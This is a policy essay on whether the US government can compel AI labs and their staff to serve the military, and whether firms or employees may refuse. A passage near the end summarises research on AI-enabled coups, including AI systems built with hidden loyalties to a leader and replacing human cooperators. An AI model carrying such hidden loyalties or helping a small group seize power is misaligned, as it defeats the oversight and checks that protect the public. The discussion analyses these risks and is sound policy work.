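Officials who forced a lab to retrain its model might have to depend on the people who had objected. Anyone who shared the Pentagon's fear of a poisoned Claude would have even more reason to distrust a version that Anthropic's engineers had trained under threat of prosecution. A willing supplier would be safer for the government, and Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters when officials ask.

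**Building a new model.** The Pentagon might find that a general-purpose chatbot is too slow or too unreliable to fly drones, and order the lab to develop something better. The Act supports this demand least, because the lab would have to create a product it had never offered. The lab could refuse on Baker's reading of the statute, but might have to accept the contract on the government's broader reading. Even then, its researchers would have to work for months on a project that depends on their judgement throughout, and officials would struggle to tell honest failure from half-hearted effort.

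The Act would work better for controlling the lab's computing power than for compelling its researchers. The government could ration chips or data centre capacity, much as it rationed metals during the Korean War, and give that capacity to a lab that wanted the work. It could also pay the willing lab under Title III. This would hurt the refusing lab without forcing its staff to do anything.

The government would have a stronger case for compelling a lab if that lab had a model no rival could match. The government's interest in Anthropic's Mythos model, while it was still defending the company's exclusion, suggests that a lab could have such a model. A court would also more readily accept that such a model was essential to national defence.

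### What Congress and the president might change

Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Act has always needed periodic renewal, and Congress had extended it from January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then extended it to December in a stopgap funding law, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, as Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

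The Act lapsed briefly in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add a priority rating to existing ones, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone. They can keep enforcing contracts that already have a rating. A lab with no rated contract would therefore be safe from a new Title I order until Congress renewed the law. Renewal is likely, because much ordinary defence purchasing depends on the Act.

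On 15 April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve H.R. 7688, a bill that would renew the Act for five years and narrow Title I. The support that Warren and Kim feared for had therefore survived, at least in that committee. Under the bill, the president could use Title I's compulsory powers only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared. He also generally could not control a material's distribution to civilians for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

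The bill might have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, since he would have needed a declared emergency plausibly connected to a dispute over contract terms. But presidents declare national emergencies freely and leave them in place for years, so a determined administration might find one that fitted. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment in June that would put the same limits into the annual defence bill.

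Other parts of the defence bill could strengthen the government's claim to what companies deliver. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its reforms would shift the burden of proof to contractors, who would have to justify restrictions on technical data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that both chambers' versions would presume "government purpose rights" in everything a contractor delivers, unless the contractor could prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. These rights generally let the government use the material and share it with other contractors for its own purposes.

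The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wanting them, since it can end up unable to repair equipment it has paid for. The Chamber accepts that readiness can be a legitimate concern but prefers mediation. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions in October. If the final wording covered AI models, a lab that delivered its weights under a contract might have to prove that it had kept control of them. A lab that sold only access to a model on its own servers would have delivered much less.

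Congress could also make compulsion less necessary by deciding which military uses of AI are acceptable. It has begun to do so in the 2026 defence act, which includes a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Rozenshtein thinks that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen. That may be optimistic, because Anthropic also had moral objections that a statute would not necessarily satisfy.

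The executive branch has other ways to pressure a lab. In October, Emil Michael vowed to use tools including export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls could cut a lab off from foreign customers, though they could not make it supply anything. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished government framework for AI models. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing them with foreign governments.

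The U.S. government may also become more involved in protecting model weights. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government should treat the security of leading labs as a national security responsibility, because it is too important to leave to private business decisions. The concern is serious, since foreign spies have obvious reasons to want the weights. But depending on how officials went about it, better protection against theft could also give them the access to a lab's systems they would need to copy the weights themselves.

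## Could an AI lab's employees refuse?

Officials may be able to order a lab to serve the Pentagon, but they cannot order a particular engineer to stay and do the work. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. A US president can ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days when it endangers national health or safety, but under the same statute no individual has to work without consent. An engineer's refusal may not stop the work, though, because the company can often find someone else.

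### Petitions and court briefs

Signing a petition requires little sacrifice from each employee. Petitioning worked at Google in 2018 but failed there in 2026, after staff had lost many of the channels they had used to organise. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, asked the company to end its military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Google kept the contracts. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that staff leverage had never been very direct and had always meant making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth.

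Alex Turner, who organised the petition to Jeff Dean, used vacation days in March 2026 to write 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight rules for executives. Under his proposal, Google's chief scientist would appoint a body to review contracts, and a yearly report would tell all AI staff if executives had overridden it. As concessions to the sales side, Turner gave the cloud division two of the body's seven seats and capped delays at ten days. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. Their subordinates told Turner he would not hear back for months, and Google signed the Pentagon contract that April. Turner's account in *Why I left Google DeepMind* gives only his side, and he allows that there may have been some legitimate complication.

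More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic hours after it sued. They warned that punishing the company would harm American competitiveness in AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Four days later they also filed in the Washington appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. One signatory, Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, accepted that the government may drop a contract it dislikes, but thought the supply chain designation went much too far. He considered the risk to his career and expected little damage.

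The brief did not save Anthropic in Washington. Its clearest known effect was to add to the Pentagon's doubts about Google.

### Quitting, or threatening to

In March 2016, while Apple was fighting the FBI, Markoff, Benner and Chen reported in the New York Times that some Apple engineers might balk at writing the software the bureau wanted, and that others might quit. They had spoken to more than half a dozen current and former employees. Employees already had a good idea who would be asked to write it. Joseph DeMarco, a former prosecutor who had filed a brief on the government's side, told the paper that if every engineer able to write the code quit, and Apple could prove it to the judge, the company would not have to comply. He thought both conditions were doubtful. The FBI got into the phone before any engineer had to decide whether to write the software.

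Employees of an AI lab have once got what they wanted by threatening to leave, though the dispute did not involve a government. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board reinstated Altman within days. These employees were supporting their chief executive, and many also had shares whose value depended on the outcome. Far fewer employees sign letters against Pentagon contracts, which usually means opposing their chief executive.

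OpenAI's own Pentagon deal led to one prominent resignation. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware and robotics since 2024, left in early March 2026, days after Altman had promised to renegotiate. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear and offered a workable path for national security work. Early reports overstated her seniority. The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026) carries a correction saying that other people led the robotics and consumer hardware divisions. The contract remained in place after she left, as Google's did after Turner left.

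A resignation can still matter by showing that an employee's commitments are real. Turner argues that people who sign a pledge against autonomous weapons, and then stay while their company sells unrestricted AI to the military, teach everyone that such pledges are safe to ignore. But employees who leave lose any influence inside the company. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, told Breese that she saw value in fighting from within. She had tried to do so from her return to work in August 2025 until the news of the Pentagon contract in April 2026. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss Google's Israeli contract at a team meeting. Links she posted to news articles disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", because of a policy against aggressive language.

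### Protesting and refusing tasks

That contract was Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and roughly 20 more within a week. It said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices, while the organisers said some had only been standing nearby. According to Breese, the $1.2 billion contract barred the two companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies, which would have made it hard for Google to grant what the protesters wanted.

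In 2025 Microsoft ended the jobs of two engineers who had interrupted its fiftieth anniversary event in April, one who interrupted a keynote in May, and four involved in protests on its campus in August, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. That August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September it cut the unit off from some cloud storage and AI services.

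Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which relied partly on leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft. The protests probably helped by keeping the subject in the news, but the company acted only after it had evidence that a customer was breaking its terms. It kept its other business with the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that the unit had planned to move the data to Amazon. Microsoft was also refusing a foreign government, which could not punish it the way Hegseth punished Anthropic.

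The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects US employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It usually doesn't protect them when they object to a customer, unless they can connect the objection to their own jobs. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that workers who occupy their employer's building can lose the Act's protection. Employees also lose it if they do some of their assigned work and refuse the rest while still being paid. The Act does not protect supervisors, and this excludes many of the senior researchers whose refusal would hurt a lab most.

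No general US law lets people refuse work on moral grounds. Congress gave many health workers the right to refuse to take part in abortions, but engineers who object to weapons have no similar right. An engineer with a religious objection has more protection, because employers must try to accommodate religious belief. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that a Jehovah's Witness who quit when his employer moved him to making tank turrets was entitled to unemployment benefits, but the ruling did not give him his job back.

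California law forbids employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in an illegal act. This would help an employee whose lab was breaking surveillance law. It would do little for someone who thinks a legal use is wrong, and a contract for "all lawful uses" is designed to cover those uses.

### The DeepMind union

Staff at DeepMind's London headquarters are trying to gain through collective bargaining what the law does not give them. In early May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU announced a 98% vote in favour of the bid, but only its members at DeepMind had voted. The result shows how keen the organisers were, but it is weak evidence of what the rest of the roughly 1,000 London staff thought.

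The organisers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

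Research strikes would fit the problem better than a right to refuse projects. In 2018 a Google engineer could decline to work on Maven because it was a separate piece of software. The Pentagon now buys the same general model that Google sells to everyone else, so almost anyone who improves Gemini also improves the military's copy. A researcher with a contractual right to refuse weapons projects might never be assigned anything classed as one.

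Google declined to recognise the unions in a letter of 19 May, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). It offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, and a Google spokesperson called this "a standard next step" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). By 1 December the dispute was heading for a vote of about 1,200 London staff. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based partly on anonymous organisers, reports that the unions need more yes votes than no votes and that the organisers hope over half the office will take part. The anonymous organisers told Steinhorn that managers first called unions undemocratic and now argue that bargaining may cover only hours and holiday pay.

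Google's management has a good legal argument for refusing to bargain over ethics. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to cover more. A union that wins the recognition vote could still press for an ethics clause, and Google might accept one to avoid a long public dispute.

A strike would raise a different legal problem. British unions are protected from being sued for calling a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a broadcasting union from blocking transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa, because a protest against apartheid was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the dispute might have qualified if the union had asked for a contract term excusing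 its members from such broadcasts. The DeepMind organisers are asking for something very similar, but they could not be sure of winning, because a judge in a later House of Lords case doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an industrial one by rewording its demand.

Since the end of October, British unions have had a right to seek access to workplaces and speak to staff who are not members. Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross, where DeepMind is based (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). That may help unions reach employees who never saw the April letter, though letting Prospect in does not mean Google has recognised it.

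### Telling outsiders

Leaks and whistleblowing have achieved at least as much as formal protest. Mark Klein's documents gave AT&T's customers much of their evidence, and Google's staff could organise against Maven only because someone told them about it. The Microsoft case also depended on information from insiders.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report particular wrongs to particular authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks at large AI developers. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and the largest labs must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the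 federal government", so an employee who fears what the Pentagon might legally do with a model would need protection from another source.

US law also protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking, gross waste or abuse of authority to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. It does not protect someone who gives classified information to a newspaper, which can be a crime. The European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act, but the act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

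In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety and similar wrongs. Workers generally need a stronger justification for going to the press than for telling their employer or a regulator, and the Act does not protect disclosures that break the law, including the Official Secrets Act. An employment contract cannot remove these rights, so DeepMind's lifelong ban on negative opinions could not lawfully have stopped an employee from reporting a crime, though it may have frightened people out of saying many other things. Liguori told Breese she had been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of being sued was different.

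A DeepMind engineer has filed a legal claim against Google that tests how far British law protects dissent at work. He distributed flyers in the London offices asking colleagues "Is your paycheck worth this?" and emailed them about Google's abandoned weapons pledge. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, he argues that Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and that the flyers and emails were whistleblowing. Google disputes his account and concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. British equality law protects serious philosophical beliefs. The whistleblowing claim looks harder to win, because much of what he told colleagues was already public.

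### Work that few people can see

All these methods depend on employees knowing what they are objecting to. On a classified network they usually cannot know, as the April letter to Pichai pointed out, and a cleared employee who does see the prompts may not tell the others.

Executives may be as poorly informed as employees. Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. An employee could therefore win a promise about how a customer will use a model from a chief executive who cannot find out whether the customer is complying.

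Secrecy also lets a company choose whom it asks, as Yahoo's executives did when they kept the email scanning from their security team. A lab can do the same by giving secret work only to staff with a security clearance, since those who dislike military work are unlikely to apply for one. Few of the people who know most about the work would then refuse it.

### Finding someone else

A company can usually replace one employee who objects, and if the whole company refuses, the government can often turn to another. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis that Google gave up in 2018, according to Nolan's report on the court brief.

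AI researchers are harder to replace than most software engineers. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs for years because it worries about losing people, and that newcomers are hard to train because the field moves so fast. Turner's campaign relied on that scarcity but failed. Star researchers can usually find another job easily, but they do not want to abandon their projects and colleagues, and most of the other leading labs have signed similar contracts.

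A strike avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to give up a job for good. Liguori told Steinhorn that the big models need continuous maintenance and their makers "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think one was close. No AI lab has yet faced a strike that would test her claim. Only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers in other occupations, so organizers of an American strike would have little union membership to build on.

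### When AI does the work

AI may weaken the position of even the scarcest researchers. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, the company reported in a securities filing that Infobae covered in October. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the speed of the change is more informative than the exact percentage.

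These figures could mean that each remaining engineer matters more. If one person now supervises work that once needed a large team, losing that person delays more of that work. But the company also needs fewer willing people to finish a controversial project. If Apple's engineers had walked out in 2016, the company might have had nobody able to write the software the FBI wanted. A company in the same position today could have an AI model do much of the job and would need only a few people to check the result. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

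*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought (2025), examines how a small group, possibly including a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and those people can refuse. Once AI can do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems trained to be loyal to the leader personally. Replacing a lab's engineers with AI would remove people who might notice an abuse, object to it or tell the press. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that otherwise seem normal, and that a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful models.

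Employees have often failed to act as a check on government demands. Telephone company staff kept the NSA's secret for four years, Yahoo's mail engineers installed the scanning software, and Google's researchers did not stop the 2026 contract. But the threat of refusal has sometimes worked. In March 2004 President Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata after senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. He would have had less reason to give way if he could have replaced them with loyal software. The argument that employees are a check is therefore more convincing for a flagrant abuse of power, which many people would refuse to assist, than for a disputed contract that many employees support.

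A second objection is that AI could refuse more reliably than people do. A model trained to reject illegal orders would have no mortgage or lawsuit to worry about, and every copy would behave in much the same way. Davidson and his co-authors propose something similar, recommending that AI systems be built to follow the law and that outsiders check them for secret loyalties. But whoever controls the training also controls what the model will refuse. Google has already promised the Pentagon that it will adjust its safety filters on request, and the Pentagon treated Anthropic's power to shape future versions of Claude as a reason to exclude the company.

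It may also be too early to expect a workforce of perfectly loyal machines. Current models still make mistakes and sometimes ignore instructions, and people at Anthropic were leading about three quarters of its research in August. A leader who dismissed everyone likely to object would be relying on systems that nobody yet knows how to make dependable. That offers some protection for now, but labs are working hard to make their models more dependable for commercial reasons.

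## Should a firm be able to refuse an elected government?

A firm's refusal can look like a safeguard or an obstruction, depending on whether the government is wrong or right. Refusal is a harder problem when it comes from a company than from an individual engineer, because nobody elected company executives, and a few of them now control technology that armies and police forces want.

### The case for leaving it to officials

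Voters can remove a president, and Congress can summon a Secretary of War, but the public has no such power over a company's chief executive. Hegseth made this argument when he cut off Anthropic in February 2026. In a post that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced in full, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In April he told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that Anthropic's terms were "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". Lawfare reported that Emil Michael called the company's stance "undemocratic" and objected to any one company dictating policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

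Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute leaves companies more room, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it may not enjoy the benefits of being embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. It argued there that once a company's product is part of military operations, officials may treat conditions on its use as a security concern, even if the company means no harm.

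During the Apple dispute, James Comey argued in *We Could Not Look the Survivors in the Eye* (2016) that the balance between privacy and safety should not be set by "corporations that sell stuff for a living". He said the same of the FBI, "which investigates for a living", and wanted the American people to decide. His position is harder to fault than Hegseth's, but it is also harder to square with the FBI's actions at the time, when it was asking a judge to stretch a 1789 law to cover a question that Congress had left alone. Comey could have answered that Americans had already chosen to govern searches through warrants and judges.

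### The case for letting a supplier walk away

TechNet and three other trade associations supported Anthropic in court, arguing that a buyer and seller who cannot agree on terms should part without a penalty. They did not claim that companies should make military policy. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where they can, and those products come with commercial terms. The groups said that nothing in procurement law lets an agency find that a seller is a security risk because of a disagreement over such terms. If agencies could do so, they said, technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth it. According to a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative legal group, Anthropic has a right to configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and the Pentagon has a right to refuse them.

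Thayer and the trade associations agree on more than their briefs suggest, since both accept that a company can decline and an agency can leave. They disagree about products the military already depends on. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't suit it. That option would not immediately help an army in the middle of a war.

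Still, the Pentagon had accepted Claude with both limits in force. Dependence on a product is a good reason to settle the terms before integrating it and to insist on an orderly exit, which Anthropic had offered, but not to punish the company through its other customers.

The appeals court's September ruling weakened the suppliers' position. The Computer and Communications Industry Association was one of TechNet's three partners in the brief. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the supply chain act, as the majority read it, a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". The association's members have an interest because they sell to the government, but the worry follows from the majority's definitions. The judges took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, which any licence restriction does.

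### Is a usage limit a veto?

The government's lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto". Anthropic said it was describing what its model could safely do. Hegseth's comparison with Boeing is useful because aircraft do come with limits. The manufacturer knows when the airframe will fail, so the flight manual sets a maximum speed and load, and nobody regards this as interference in air strategy. A manufacturer that wanted to choose targets would be claiming a different power.

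Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare was mostly like a limit in an aircraft's flight manual, because it rested mainly on Claude's unreliability. Its limit on mass surveillance was closer to a policy, because Amodei objected partly to what the law allowed.

Each limit ruled out a category of use in advance and gave Anthropic no say over particular missions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other restriction on operational decisions. Only its reported offer to grant exceptions by telephone would have required someone at the company to decide individual cases.

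A limit also works more like a veto if the seller can enforce it. Anthropic could not enforce its limits, but OpenAI says that it can, through safety systems it controls. Tillipman points out that nobody outside knows whether those systems or the "all lawful uses" clause would prevail if the systems blocked something the clause allowed. Sam Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would tolerate the safety systems even if they annoyed it. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they define the forbidden uses by reference to existing law and policy, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret them. If so, the dispute with Anthropic was more about who would interpret the limits than about whether there would be any.

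Arms sellers sometimes restrict how a buyer may use a weapon. The United States sells weapons to allies on condition that they use them for purposes such as legitimate self-defence. Hegseth could fairly reply that the seller in that case is an elected government.

### When the government decides what "lawful" means

People who see firms as a useful check argue that the law can lag behind technology and that officials can break or bend it. Amodei makes the first argument. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". An agency that lawfully holds records on millions of people was once limited by the number of analysts it could pay to read them. A capable model removes that limit without anyone changing the law. Rozenshtein (2026) distrusts private limits on government power, but concedes in *Congress—Not the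 Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that "lawful" now "covers a lot more territory than it used to".

The history of telephone surveillance supports the second argument. The carriers that helped the NSA after 2001 relied on a legal theory that they could not read and that the Justice Department later partly disowned. What followed is more troubling because a court ordered it. From 2006 the FISA court made carriers hand over call records in bulk, under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Its interpretation of "relevant" was secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about it, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out, but he could not explain why. Snowden's leaks revealed it in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the collection.

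AI contracts whose terms defer to the law have this problem too. OpenAI's amended agreement provides that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman notes that "intentionally" might leave out information about Americans that turns up while the system is doing something else. When a dispute arises, the government is usually the only one deciding what the terms allow. A contractor that disagrees must normally keep working and claim money afterwards. Even that process doesn't cover the type of agreement Anthropic held in 2025, unless the two sides write a disputes process into it.

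At the April hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen asked Hegseth whether a human would always be in the loop when AI was used for lethal targeting. He answered, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." Many of the American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

None of this shows that a company would interpret the law better than the government. Its lawyers know less about the operation than the government's do, and they answer to shareholders. In March 2004, Justice Department officials, including Comey, refused to approve the NSA's programme, while the carriers kept cooperating with it. Firms have done the most good when they have made someone else rule on the question. Yahoo lost its case but forced the government to defend its directives before judges, and the carrier that asked for a court order in 2006 at least brought in a judge. Seeking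 an outside ruling is a more modest role than guarding the public against its government, and it is easier to justify.

### Refusing a good order

Anyone who trusts firms to refuse bad orders has to accept that they can also refuse good ones. Rozenshtein asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine that a different administration is in office in 2029 and xAI refuses to let the government use its models to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law. He thinks the president should be able to stop doing business with xAI, whose Grok model the Pentagon has deployed on classified networks despite Grok's record of biased and antisemitic output.

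In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to the coast of Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the risk of escalation, but an elected government fighting an invasion had to change its plans because one businessman in another country disagreed with them.

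The rule that the trade associations want works fairly well in these cases. The seller may decline, the buyer may leave, and neither may punish the other, no matter who is president or who runs the company. Treating firms as guardians works badly, because the idea's appeal depends on whether people agree with the firm's opinions, and someone who admired Anthropic's limits might be appalled by xAI's.

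How much a refusal matters depends on whether the government can find another supplier. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that if Anthropic declined, "there are other sources", according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). If other suppliers are available, a refusal does little harm and gives the public little protection. When only one company can supply something, as with Starlink, its refusal could stop an abuse or a legitimate defence. It is therefore an exaggeration to call a replaceable supplier's refusal either a grave danger or a strong protection for the public.

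### Leaving it to Congress

Rozenshtein argues that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should set these rules, which should not depend on the ethics of the current chief executive or the politics of the current secretary. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public is entitled to know about their use. Unlike a contract, which binds only its signatories, a statute applies to every supplier and lasts beyond the next election. Daniel Castro of the technology policy think tank ITIF also asked who should set the limits, in an article summarised in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to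 abuse.

Michael appeals to the same principle when he complains about companies adding to "what Congress has passed." But Congress has passed few substantive rules on military AI, so in practice his standard leaves the decision with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews several proposals that members of Congress have introduced this year. Until one of them becomes law, a company that declines certain uses is not overriding a decision by Congress.

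Congress can also fail, by acting late or by approving afterwards what officials did without permission. And enforcing a statute requires someone to notice when officials break it, which is difficult if the only outsider who knows about the work is the company doing it.

### The telephone companies as the hard case

When Congress debated in 2007 and 2008 whether to excuse the carriers that had helped the NSA, it had to consider whether a company should judge the legality of a government request at all.

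Supporters of immunity thought a firm should not be able to refuse. Two former attorneys general, Benjamin Civiletti and Dick Thornburgh, and William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA, argued in the Wall Street Journal that companies should be able to rely on assurances from the highest levels of government. The law has long protected a bystander who helps a police officer on request, because the bystander cannot stop to check the officer's authority. A telephone company likewise cannot see the intelligence behind a request. If it fears ruinous lawsuits, it will hesitate next time, perhaps when hours matter. The Senate intelligence committee considered that risk unacceptable. Supporters also thought the customers were suing the wrong party, since the government had designed the programme and kept its legal reasoning secret.

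This argument is persuasive for October 2001 but much less so for 2005, when the carriers had been receiving renewal letters for four years and had plenty of time to consult their lawyers.

Opponents, among them Senators Russ Feingold and Christopher Dodd, could reply that the law did not require companies to judge constitutional questions. Under the 1978 rules, a company lawyer only had to check that the carrier held a court order or the required certification, which required no secret information. Feingold warned that if Congress excused carriers that had accepted something less, future companies would learn that they could ignore the requirement. The lawsuits were also among the few ways to get a judge to rule on the programme.

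The two sides were partly answering different questions, namely whether the programme was legal and whether the companies should be liable for it. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed to separate these questions by making the government the defendant instead of the companies. A court could then have decided whether the programme was lawful, and the companies would have owed nothing. Supporters of full immunity objected that the litigation would still risk exposing secrets, and the Senate rejected the amendment in February 2008.

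Substitution was the best of the options. It would have protected companies that had trusted the president while leaving his legal theory open to review. The act that passed did nearly the reverse. Under it, a written assurance was enough, even if it was wrong or fell short of the 1978 standard. Congress kept the principle that carriers check paperwork and do not judge programmes, but it accepted weaker paperwork after the fact.

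An AI lab that signs an "all lawful uses" clause has no comparable document to check. No statute specifies who must certify that a military use of its model is legal, or what wording they must use. O'Keefe's proposal might provide such a document for the most dangerous uses. A lab could ask whether Congress had approved the deployment and refuse if it had not, without having to defend its own views on war or surveillance. But the approval would not show whether officials were staying within its limits.
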